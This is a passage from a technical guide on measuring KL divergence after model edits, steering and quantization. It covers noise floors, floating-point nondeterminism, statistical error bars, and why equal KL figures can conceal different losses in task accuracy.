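Zeroing neurons and output vector editing with up to 5 updates have almost the same KL divergence, but zeroing neurons leaves most passages recoverable, while output vector editing leaves about a quarter. Steering achieves nearly the same suppression as output vector editing with up to 5 updates, but its KL divergence is about 160 times as high. Raising the limit for output vector editing from 5 to 20 updates makes most of the remaining passages unrecoverable and increases the KL divergence about fivefold.

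Drawing a curve requires a sensible range of strengths. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds the widest range over which the text for each behaviour does not degenerate, then tests five evenly spaced strengths within it, generating four samples per prompt at each. *CircuitSteer* (2026) excludes results outside a fixed window of normalized perplexity, as well as effects too small to distinguish from noise. Both approaches prevent a method from looking better because of settings that ruin the text, but reports should still show the excluded settings, because a narrow usable range is itself a drawback.

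A stronger edit also does not always bring more success. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model and proves that most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as steering becomes stronger. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak later than others, which leaves a range of useful strengths. Beyond that range, the distribution collapses onto a few tokens. Experiments on eleven language models support the prediction. On the curve of success against KL divergence, strengthening the edit past the useful range would increase divergence and reduce success.

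Researchers can also cap the KL divergence and compare success rates. At each step, *Neural Procedural Memory* selects the largest candidate strength that keeps the divergence from the unsteered distribution below a threshold. In this setup, a low KL divergence mainly reflects the threshold, so readers have to judge the method by its success rate.

### Success rates depend on the harness too

Comparing at equal success works only if both laboratories define success the same way. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods, mostly on three models, applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model. The average success rate was about 96 per cent under the evaluation that editing researchers normally use. Under an evaluation closer to ordinary question answering, it was 39 per cent on QAEdit, a benchmark they built from questions in three existing datasets.

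The usual evaluation gives the model only the question and uses teacher forcing on the correct answer. It stops the output at the length of the correct answer and counts matching tokens. The realistic evaluation adds instructions before the question, lets the model write its own answer until it stops naturally, and uses another language model to judge the result. The table gives success rates on QAEdit for Llama 3 8B.

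| Method | Usual evaluation | Realistic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |

GRACE almost never succeeds under the realistic evaluation. Under the usual one, it would count as nearly equal to ROME in success, and a comparison of their KL divergences would seem fair. Yang and colleagues attribute the steep falls in the scores of GRACE and WISE mainly to false statements that the edited models add after the correct answer and that the usual evaluation cuts off. Adding instructions to the prompt, with the rest of the usual evaluation unchanged, also lowered GRACE's score on Llama 3 8B from 99.8 to 41.2 per cent.

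None of these choices changes the edited model, so its KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts stays the same while its success rate changes. A method can therefore move onto or off the curve only because of how the harness scores answers.

### The number of edits

KL divergence can grow as more edits are made, but the rate varies. If several small edits change the logits at a position in the same way, the square rule makes the divergence grow with the square of their number, whereas if the changes are unrelated, it grows in proportion to their number. A hundred equal edits could therefore produce 10,000 times the divergence of one edit in the first case and 100 times in the second, as long as the total change remains small. Growth can be much slower when each test prompt is closely related to only one edited fact, because most of the other edits barely affect that prompt. Dividing the total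 divergence by the number of edits therefore does not give a reliable figure per edit.

Inserting facts together also differs from inserting them one after another. Liu and colleagues inserted them together because each sequential edit shifts the keys that represent protected knowledge, while software commonly keeps using the keys calculated before the first edit. Later edits then rely on outdated keys to protect that knowledge.

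Hakimi and colleagues applied the same 100 requests to OLMo-7B in three different orders without restoring the weights. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 16.59 before editing. With up to 5 updates per request, the average increase was 1.3 after 50 requests and 52.9 after 100. The final increase ranged from 1.5 to 107.7 depending on the order, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 for REVS. Testing only after 50 requests would have missed most of the increase, and testing only one order could have made the method look almost harmless or severely damaging.

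Success can also decline. Yang and colleagues found that average success under realistic evaluation dropped to about 10 per cent after 1,000 sequential edits. A curve measured for single edits therefore does not describe a model that has received many. For sequential editing, a harness should measure both KL divergence and success at several points in the sequence, retesting earlier edits each time.

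## How precision, software and sample size limit what a difference means

The noise floor is the KL divergence that a harness reports when it compares an unedited model with itself. It would be zero with exact arithmetic, but the same weights can produce slightly different logits in two runs. An edit with a KL divergence near the floor may have had almost no effect. Differences well above the floor can still come from the choice of prompts or from randomness in the editing method.

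### Measuring the noise floor

Running the unedited model through the same steps as an edited one measures the floor, which is the KL divergence that the procedure produces without any edit. The llama.cpp developers saved the logits of the 16-bit version of Llama 3 8B, ran that version again and compared the results. The mean KL divergence was 0.00055 nats, about 40 per cent of the 0.00136 nats they report for 8-bit quantization and about 22 times the 0.000025 nats between the BF16 and FP16 versions of the model.

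The developers attribute the 0.00055 to the saved file, which stores the logits as 16-bit integers, but rounding alone seems too small to explain it. If the logits at a position span 40 units, 65,536 evenly spaced values lie about 0.0006 apart. By the square rule for small changes, rounding to those values would cause a divergence of about 0.00000002 nats. The conversion may also cut off the lowest logits, or the GPU may have computed different logits in the second run. The comparison of BF16 with FP16 also used a saved file, but it ran on a CPU with a different revision of the program. Whatever the cause, 0.00055 is the floor for that model, harness and hardware.

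The floor can differ between models. On the same GPU and revision, the 8-bit version of Llama 2 7B had a KL divergence of 0.00037, which is below the floor for Llama 3.

Repeating a run exactly can make the noise floor look too low. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) ran unedited Qwen3-8B in BF16 on 256 texts of 768 tokens each. When they reused the same kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU), the results were identical to the last bit. With other kernels, or with the model split across two or four GPUs, the divergence was 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text, or roughly 0.0002 to 0.0003 nats per token.

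An edited model will rarely have the same rounding errors as the reference model. Quantized weights often need different kernels, and any change to the weights alters the intermediate values and therefore how they round. A KL divergence of zero between two identical runs of the reference model mainly confirms that both received the same input. Changing the kernels or the GPU between the two runs gives a more realistic estimate of the divergence that rounding alone causes. So does making an edit so slight that it changes little except the rounding.

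### Why the floor cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting the floor from the 8-bit figure for Llama 3 would leave 0.00080 nats. This is the edit's true divergence only if the noise and the edit's effect are unrelated. Let d be the edit's effect on the logits and e the noise. Under the square rule, the measured divergence is half the variance of their sum, and

variance(d + e) = variance(d) + variance(e) + 2 · covariance(d, e)

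Subtracting the floor removes the variance of e but leaves the covariance, which can be positive or negative. With a measured value of 0.001355 and a floor of 0.000551, the true divergence could be as low as (√0.001355 − √0.000551)², or 0.00018, and as high as (√0.001355 + √0.000551)², or 0.0036. It would be near these limits only if the noise and the edit were very closely related. Subtraction would be roughly right on average if the rounding errors were random, but a file format that cuts off low logits distorts every comparison in a similar way.

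The calculation also assumes that both runs had the same amount of noise, which is doubtful if the 8-bit model uses different kernels. Publishing both the measured value and the floor is safer.

### Precision of the logits and the calculation

BF16 covers a wider range of values than FP16, but in coarser steps. The table applies the square rule to logits between 16 and 32, assuming the two runs have independent rounding errors. The last column comes from *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, which compared running a language model on the whole text at once with running the same model token by token, reusing stored intermediate results.

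| Format | Step between neighbouring values | Predicted KL from rounding, at most | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.125 | 0.0013 nats | 0.0011 nats |
| FP16 | 0.0156 | 0.00002 nats | 0.000018 nats |

The close agreement may be partly luck, because rounding inside the network also contributes. In 32-bit precision (FP32), the measured divergence was only 0.00000000008 nats. The BF16 divergence is nearly as large as that from 8-bit quantization in llama.cpp's results, although the models differ.

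Saving logits in a less precise format than the model produced can therefore introduce rounding error larger than the effect of a small edit. The same study quantized Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 8 bits by two methods and found that converting the FP16 logits to BF16 before the calculation changed the reported divergences by 31 to 124 per cent.

The calculation itself adds further error. For one of the 8-bit models, which had a true mean divergence of 0.00045 nats, PyTorch's function in FP16 gave a mean 19 per cent too low and negative values for 30 per cent of the tokens. The same calculation in FP32 removed the error in the mean. For the 4-bit and 3-bit versions, with divergences of 0.1 to 1 nat, the FP16 result was within about 0.1 per cent of the true value. A harness can avoid most of this error by keeping the logits in their original precision and doing the calculation in FP32 or higher.

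### Using a quantized model as the reference

When the reference is an 8-bit model, as in *Task-Phase-Conditioned Expert Routing Is Not a Reliable Proxy for Quantization Sensitivity*, the KL figure depends on how similar that model's errors are to the candidate's. If the errors are unrelated, the figure is roughly the sum of the two models' divergences from the original. Similar errors partly cancel out, which makes the candidate look closer to the original than it is.

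The table uses the square rule to estimate what llama.cpp's developers might have found with the 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B as the reference.

| Candidate | Measured KL from 16-bit model | Estimated KL from 8-bit model, unrelated errors | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| q6_K | 0.0055 | 0.0068 | 0.0014 to 0.0122 |
| q4_K_M | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.020 to 0.046 |

The 8-bit reference matters more for the 6-bit candidate because that candidate's own error is smaller. Two 6-bit candidates could swap ranks if one was made with the same recipe as the reference. The original model would also appear damaged, because it would diverge from its 8-bit copy by about 0.0014 nats. A laboratory that cannot run the 16-bit model on the whole test text could run it on a small part to check whether the ranking holds.

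### Why the same weights give different logits

The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, because 0.0016 is less than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078. Adding 0.0027 next still gives 1, for the same reason. In FP32, both orders give 1.0043.

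Each logit is a sum of thousands of products. To save time, a GPU can add up parts of such a sum separately and then combine the results. The kernel determines how the sum is split. Small differences in one layer pass into the next and eventually reach the logits.

On a shared server, one user's results vary even though every kernel is deterministic, because other people's requests affect the batch size and efficient kernels divide the work differently for small and large batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the variation in a language model's usual operations to this, rather than to the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time, but the result for one row changed when the GPU computed that row alone instead of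 together with 2,047 others.

The company then asked Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. It got 80 different replies, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. With kernels that keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Lu and Ni found a much smaller effect of batch size. Whether they processed 8 texts or 256 at once, 99.3 per cent of the tokens' log-probabilities agreed and the KL divergence was 0.000, provided the program kept the same selection of kernels. A likely reason is that they scored existing texts, so even eight texts supplied thousands of tokens at once. A model that is generating text handles only one new token per reply at each step. KL measurements with teacher forcing also score existing texts, so batch size may matter less for them than for generated replies, but the choice of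 kernel still matters.

The type of GPU influences that choice. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications in FP32 on three types of NVIDIA GPU. With NVIDIA's own library, none gave bit-identical results on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99 per cent of the output values differed, by at most a few millionths of the output's scale. The GPUs also contain specialised matrix units, which NVIDIA does not fully document and whose internal rounding varies between generations. Kernels that avoid these units and fix the order of addition gave identical results on all three GPUs. These kernels cover the matrix multiplications but not other steps such as attention, in which the model combines information from different tokens.

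Some apparent hardware noise comes from the date in a chat template. Cooper and colleagues found that when tests using Llama 3.2's template ran across two days, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts could diverge between GPUs, even though none would have diverged otherwise.

Yuan and colleagues tested models under 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics benchmark, the text differed between set-ups for more than 90 per cent of problems under BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent under FP32. These percentages exaggerate the change in the distributions, because a tiny shift can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens and change the rest of the reply. KL divergence on a fixed text changes only gradually with such shifts.

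### Differences between inference engines

An inference engine, such as llama.cpp, vLLM or SGLang, is software that runs a trained model efficiently. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists reasons why an inference engine and a training program can give different logits from the same weights. They may add the terms of the attention calculation in different orders, store intermediate results at different precisions, or merge operations into kernels differently, which changes where rounding takes place. Two inference engines could differ in the same ways.

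In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the weights, the 16-bit precision and the GPU the same, and processed one prompt at a time. Until the outputs diverged, the log-probability of the most likely token typically differed by less than 0.01. If the other tokens' log-probabilities differed by a similar amount, the KL divergence would be below about 0.00005 nats.

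Benchmark scores varied far more, by up to 16.6 percentage points. According to the study, the causes include rounding and default settings that alter the logits before the engine picks a token. A harness that reads the altered logits would count the effect of such a setting as damage from the edit. Few of the 35,000 machine learning papers surveyed in the study name the engine they used.

Keeping only the most likely tokens can turn a small difference between engines into an infinite KL divergence. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) compared vLLM and SGLang on identical weights, and the KL divergence became infinite when a sampled token fell outside one engine's top 20.

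In reinforcement learning, one program generates replies and another calculates the probabilities used in training, so the KL divergence between two programs meant to represent the same model can be measured directly. Thinking Machines Lab found that this divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes, in one stable run. It fell to zero once both programs produced identical bits. A laboratory that takes its reference logits from one engine and its edited model's logits from another could measure a divergence of similar size even if the edit had changed nothing.

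vLLM and SGLang now have deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one that builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. In Lu and Ni's tests, vLLM's version ran at 55 per cent of normal speed when generating text but 81 per cent when scoring existing text, which is affordable for a KL measurement. The modes do not guarantee identical logits in every case. *Vosti* (2026) found that agreement still depended on the model, the attention software and what varied between the runs.

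### How many prompts the figure needs

Suppose a harness measures an edit on 100 prompts and finds a mean KL divergence of 0.10 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts. The standard error of the mean is

0.30 / √100 = 0.03

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 0.04 to 0.16. A second laboratory using 100 other prompts from the same source could report 0.06 or 0.14 without either laboratory having made a mistake. Halving the standard error would take 400 prompts.

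This interval is only approximate, because KL values are rarely distributed symmetrically across prompts. A standard deviation three times the mean implies that a few prompts have very high values. If one prompt in 100 has a divergence of 3 nats, such prompts add 0.03 nats to the true mean. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them, in which case both the estimated mean and its standard error would be too low.

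A small sample also increases the bias from choosing an edit by its results on that sample. Lu and Ni built a program that uses a sample of text to predict the KL divergence of quantized layers, then chooses a precision for each layer. With eight sample texts, the measured divergence of the chosen models was 20 to 41 per cent above the prediction. With 256 texts, the gap shrank to 6 to 8 per cent, no worse than for models quantized uniformly to 8 or 4 bits.

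### Tokens from one document are not independent

Counting tokens instead of prompts makes a sample look larger than it is, because neighbouring tokens share a topic, a style and most of their context. If an edit harms predictions about chemistry, a chemistry article will have high divergences throughout, so its thousandth token adds much less information than a token from a new article.

For equally long documents, this similarity multiplies the variance of the mean by

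1 + (m − 1) · r

where m is the number of measured tokens per document and r is the correlation between the divergences of two tokens in the same document.

llama.cpp calculates its error bars from the spread of single tokens, assuming a normal distribution. For the q4_K_M version of Llama 3 8B without an importance matrix, it reports 0.0313 ± 0.0002. With 255 measured positions per window, an r of only 0.05 would make the variance 13.7 times as large and the error about 3.7 times, giving ± 0.0009. The true correlation may be higher or lower, and windows from the same article may also resemble each other. A laboratory can account for the similarity within each window by calculating the standard error from the window means.

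This could affect close comparisons. The smaller q4_K_S format with a matrix has a mean of 0.0320, which is 0.0007 above q4_K_M without one. If the two published errors are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.0014. Correlated tokens would widen that interval. But both versions ran on the same text, so their errors are not independent, and accounting for that could narrow it.

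### Paired comparison and resampling

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the statistics of experiments to language model tests, with a comparison of two models as an example. The same approach suits a comparison of two edits. If the harness tests both edits on the same prompts, it can subtract one edit's KL divergence from the other's for each prompt and calculate the standard error of these differences. Prompts that produce a high KL divergence under both edits then add little noise.

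Suppose edit A has a mean KL divergence of 0.10 nats on 100 prompts, and edit B has a mean of 0.12 nats on the same prompts. Each has a standard deviation of 0.30 nats, and their values have a correlation of 0.95 across prompts.

| Method | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the samples as separate | 0.02 | 0.042 | −0.063 to 0.103 |
| Pairing by prompt | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.039 |

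The paired analysis detects a difference that the unpaired analysis of the same data does not. It requires the KL divergence for every prompt, so a reader who has only the two means and their standard errors cannot reproduce it.

Resampling, or the bootstrap, gives an interval without assuming a normal distribution. The harness draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean difference. It does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. It must draw whole prompts, because drawing single tokens would again treat them as independent. Prompts that concern the same edited fact or come from the same document should also stay together. Resampling cannot make up for rare prompts that the original sample missed.

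### Variation between repeated edits

All these intervals show how one saved model's mean might change with other text, but not what would happen if the laboratory ran the editing method again. Many methods involve chance. For example, ROME averages the key for a subject over randomly generated contexts, and some quantization methods depend on a sample of text.

llama.cpp's results show how large this variation can be. The developers quantized Llama 3 8B several times with importance matrices from different amounts of text. The iq1_S format is the smallest they tested, at 1.88 GiB.

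| Text used for the matrix | KL, q2_K | KL, iq1_S |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.337 | 2.215 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.331 | 2.294 |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.332 | 2.221 |
| 1 million tokens | 0.335 | 2.211 |
| 10 million tokens | 0.332 | 2.255 |
| Published error of each figure | ± 0.002 | ± 0.005 |

The five iq1_S figures have a standard deviation of 0.035, about seven times the published error. The versions used different amounts of text, so they are not exact repeats, but more text did not consistently improve the result. Most of the spread probably comes from which text was used to build the matrix. A laboratory that built a single iq1_S model could report 2.21 or 2.29, and its error bar would not include the other value. The spread is much smaller for q2_K.

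Measuring more test text does not reduce the variation between runs of an editing method with different random seeds. Suppose five runs give mean divergences of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.17 nats, each on enough text that sampling error is negligible. Their average is 0.11, with a standard error of 0.016. With only five runs, the 95 per cent interval for the method's average is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.15.

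In knowledge editing, the number of independent edits depends on whether facts are edited separately or together. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited one fact at a time, so each fact gives a separate edited model and resampling by fact captures the differences between edits. Liu and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts together, which gave them one edited model per run, however many prompts they tested it on. Repeating their edit with new random seeds and new selections of facts would show whether variation between runs could explain the gap between their two ZsRE figures for MEMIT on Llama.

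## Why equal KL figures can mean unequal damage

Two edits can have the same KL divergence, measured in exactly the same way, even though one has cost the model far more ability than the other. The formula compares the edited model's probabilities with the reference model's and doesn't take into account which answers are right. For example, suppose the reference model gives a right answer and a wrong one a probability of 0.5 each. An edit that raises the right answer's probability to 0.6 has the same KL divergence, 0.020 nats, as an edit that lowers it to 0.4.

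### The limit at one position

A KL figure does limit how much an edit can change at a single position. Pinsker's inequality, the same result that cast doubt on the 2023 figures for ROME and MEMIT, gives the limit:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 ), where TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

TV, or total variation distance, is the largest change in the probability of any event at that position, where an event is any set of possible next tokens, such as all tokens that begin with a digit. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats limits TV to √0.01, or 0.1, so no event's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points. The even split above almost reaches this limit. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which no change in probability can exceed anyway.

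If the published mean is 0.02 nats, the average change in a token's probability across positions cannot exceed 0.1, but the change at a single position can be larger. An edit that produces a divergence of 2 nats at one position in a hundred and none elsewhere also has a mean of 0.02, and at the affected positions a token's probability could fall from 0.90 to about 0.08.

### Why the limit does not protect a long task

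KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. If the reference model's answers are 500 tokens long and the mean is 0.02 nats per token, the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers is 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in any probability to √5, or about 2.2. Since no probability can change by more than 1, the inequality doesn't rule out a loss of any size. At 0.02 nats per token, the limit reaches 1 at 100 tokens and is uninformative from there on.

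An edit with a small KL divergence can still make a model much less accurate on long tasks. For example, an edit might lower the chance of getting each step of a calculation right from 99.9 to 98.9 per cent. If each step has only two possible outcomes, the KL divergence is 0.0077 nats per step, about a quarter of the figure for the 4-bit q4_K_M version of Llama 3 8B. In a calculation with 200 steps, all of which must be right, the chance of finishing correctly falls from 82 to 11 per cent if errors are independent and the model never corrects one.

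The same divergence could also be harmless. If the edit changed only the choice between "so" and "therefore" at each step, every calculation would still be correct.

### Similar KL, different losses in one table

llama.cpp's results for Llama 3 8B include several pairs of formats with similar KL divergences on the same text. The table also gives the mean change in the probability of the correct token, meaning the one that actually comes next in the Wikipedia text.

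| Format | Mean KL in nats | Change in probability of the correct token, in percentage points | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| q4_1 | 0.0717 | −0.93 | 6.68 |
| q4_0 | 0.0719 | −1.59 | 6.70 |
| q3_K_L, with importance matrix | 0.0731 | −0.94 | 6.67 |
| q3_K_M, without matrix | 0.1019 | −1.99 | 6.89 |
| iq3_M, with matrix | 0.1025 | −3.18 | 6.90 |

The KL divergences of q4_1 and q4_0 differ by less than half a per cent, but the correct token loses 70 per cent more probability under q4_0. However, the q4_1 probability figure may be a copying error. The documentation has the same entry, −0.927 ± 0.017, in the row above, for a different format. The margin of error also looks too small, because the changes in probability are about as widely spread for q4_1 as for q4_0, whose margin is 0.022.

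The other pairs do not depend on that entry. The q3_K_L format has a slightly higher KL divergence than q4_0 but a much smaller loss on the correct token. q3_K_M and iq3_M have almost the same KL divergence and perplexity, but their losses on the correct token differ by more than a point.

Perplexity can stay the same because it depends on the logarithms of the probabilities. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is 10 percentage points but only 0.12 nats, whereas a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is 1 percentage point but 0.69 nats. Compared with q3_K_M, iq3_M probably lowers the original model's high token probabilities more and its low ones less. Neither column shows which format would do better on a task.

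KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change made the model's predictions better or worse, so it can't distinguish noise from a loss of quality. llama.cpp's documentation suggests comparing the largest gains and losses in the correct token's probability. If they are about equal, quantization is mostly adding noise, but if the losses are much larger, the model is getting worse.

| Format, without matrix | Gain exceeded at 1% of positions | Loss exceeded at 1% of positions |
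|---|---|---|
| q8_0 | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| q4_K_M | 12.1 points | 19.6 points |
| q2_K | 25.9 points | 87.2 points |

### Changed answers behind stable accuracy

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized chat models with their 16-bit originals. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most about 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right ("flips"). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the rank correlation between KL divergence and the share of flips was 0.981.

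Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel out because models are less sure of their wrong answers. In Llama 2 70B, the average gap in probability between the best and second-best options was 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If the original model had answered 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, 30 right answers would become wrong. Another 53 wrong answers would change, and about a third of them, or 18, would become right by chance. Accuracy would fall by only about 1.2 points, although 48 answers had flipped.

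Dutta and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to grade the models' replies in two-turn conversations. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to 7.02 when the model was quantized to 4 bits. Some smaller models scored higher after quantization, which they attributed to noise in the grading. They describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed, and the change may or may not lead to visible harm.

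### Two readings of the MEMIT sweep

The same ambiguity arises in knowledge editing. When Liu and colleagues varied MEMIT's preservation weight λ on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they also used two scores to measure accuracy on MCF facts that the edit should have left alone. One is the share of queries on which the model ranks every token of the dataset's answer first, and the other is the share on which it gives a higher probability to the original answer than to the inserted one.

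| λ | KL in nats | Exact answer | Original answer preferred | Top-ranked token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 21.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 23.8% | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| 15,000 | 0.431 | 23.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 23.1% | 87.2% | 74.3% |
| 150 | 0.552 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 74.1% |

The KL divergence rises 37-fold, but both accuracy scores change by less than 3 points. The accuracy scores may be too coarse to show real drift. The strongest edit changes the top-ranked token on a quarter of the queries, but the exact-answer score gives no credit for a correct answer worded differently, and the preference score covers only two answers.

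The other reading is that much of the KL divergence comes from changes that do not matter, such as a different opening to the same answer. The ZsRE results give this some support. The KL divergence rises 22-fold, but the exact-answer score also rises, from 0.2 per cent in the unedited model to 4.8 per cent after the strongest edit. Loss of knowledge would not raise that score. It probably rises because inserting 2,000 short answers makes the model more likely to begin with a short answer.

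Liu and colleagues favour the first reading. They judged each measure by whether it ranked the edits in the same order as the movement of the edited layers' outputs on protected text. KL divergence matched that order perfectly on both datasets, while the accuracy scores matched it less reliably. But this comparison is based on how far an edit moves the model internally, not how much ability the model loses. It is therefore biased towards measures of movement and cannot decide between the two readings. A better test would be to grade the edited models' own replies for meaning at each value of λ. If the share of correct replies stayed level as the KL divergence rose, the second reading would be right.

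Their comparison shows that a method with a lower KL divergence can still reduce accuracy more. On MCF, WISE has a much lower divergence than MEMIT, but its preference score falls from 89.3 to 83.4 per cent, while MEMIT's falls only to 87.7. This may be because the KL figure covers only the first prediction after the query, while the preference score covers whole answers.

### Tests of KL as a predictor of ability

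*Displacement Is Not Direction* tests whether KL divergence predicts benchmark scores. It covers 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, on tasks that include coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. The table gives the rank correlation between KL divergence on WikiText and the average score. A value of −1 would mean a lower divergence always went with a higher score.

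| Versions included | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Low KL only (at most 0.064 for Qwen, 0.027 for Devstral) | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Score at least 99% of the original's | −0.07 | −0.23 |

KL divergence identifies badly damaged models, but it did not reliably rank the good models, the ones people usually choose between. The low-KL result is partly circular, because the study set each cut-off at a level below which the correlation was not significant. Selecting models by score avoids that problem but narrows the range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Each restricted group also has only 16 to 22 models, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation. All four authors are affiliated with ByteShape, a company whose quantized model is among those tested.

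The study's explanation does not depend on the cut-offs. For a test with one right-or-wrong result per question,

edited score = reference score + (answers that became right − answers that became wrong) / number of questions

KL divergence mainly tracks how many answers change, with correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral among the low-KL versions. The score depends on how many answers become right minus how many become wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers change, the score stays the same when 50 become right and 50 become wrong, but falls by 4 points when 30 become right and 70 become wrong.

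A model's probabilities can shift a lot while few of its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) quantized the Teuken-7B model to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics. Accuracy fell from 68.9 to 68.7 per cent and 4.84 per cent of answers flipped, but the total variation distance after the prompt was 0.56. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean KL divergence must have been at least 0.63 nats. The distance covers every token that could follow the prompt, while accuracy depends only on the relative scores of the listed answers. Much of the shift may therefore have involved words that were not answers. Qamar and colleagues say that such distances do not establish correctness.

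Two altered models with equal KL figures can differ even in how many of their predictions changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. For a given model and text, the share of positions with a different top-ranked token grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 across models and texts. A divergence of 0.04 nats could therefore correspond to a changed top token at anywhere from 2.6 to 11.3 per cent of positions. Most of the variation between texts comes from how evenly the divergence is spread across positions. Fewer predictions change when a few positions account for most of the divergence, as in worked solutions to mathematics problems.

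The square root also means that the ratio between two KL figures can overstate the difference in how often the top token changes. In llama.cpp's results for q4_K_M, the KL divergence is 2.5 times as high for Llama 3 8B as for Llama 2 7B, but the top token changes only 1.5 times as often, at 8.1 per cent of positions compared with 5.3 per cent.

Two edits with the same KL divergence can affect accuracy very differently. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B, setting some of its weights to zero, with two methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda chooses weights by both their size and how strongly their inputs are usually active. Both versions had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on text from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and nearly the same share of changed top tokens. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. Felicio gives no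 error range for these scores, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. Young (December 2025) tested models edited to refuse less, in single runs. One with a KL divergence of 0.317 lost 0.15 points on a mathematics test, while one with 0.043 lost 4.5.

### Task measurements to report with KL

KL divergence measured with teacher forcing misses errors that compound, so the accompanying tests should let the edited model write its own answers. At least one test should require many dependent steps, such as a mathematics problem or a program that has to run. A knowledge edit also needs questions about neighbouring facts, graded for meaning instead of exact wording. For quantization, the tasks should resemble the model's intended use.

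For each task, a laboratory should report how many answers became wrong and how many became right, alongside the accuracy of both models. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of agreement. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models that each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly can both be right on as few as 20 per cent of them.

The two counts also show whether a change in accuracy is larger than chance would explain. The standard error of the change is roughly the square root of the number of changed answers, divided by the number of questions. With 100 changes in 1,000 questions, it is about 1 percentage point, so 30 improvements and 70 errors are clear evidence of a loss, but 45 and 55 are not. The laboratory should also run the unedited model twice, with different kernels, to find out how many answers change because of rounding alone.

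The share of changed top tokens and the total variation distance require no further runs, because the harness already has both distributions. They matter most when the goal is to reproduce the original model's output. In speculative decoding, for example, a faster model proposes tokens and the original model accepts or rejects them. When the models sample their tokens, the chance of accepting a token at each position is one minus the total variation distance. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats at a position therefore guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, whether or not the token leads to a correct answer.

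## What to publish so that another laboratory can check the figure

A second laboratory can check a published KL divergence in four ways. It can recalculate the figure from saved logits, run the released models through the same harness, run them through a different harness, or repeat the edit from its description. Each check can catch errors that the others miss. Which checks are possible depends on what the first laboratory publishes.

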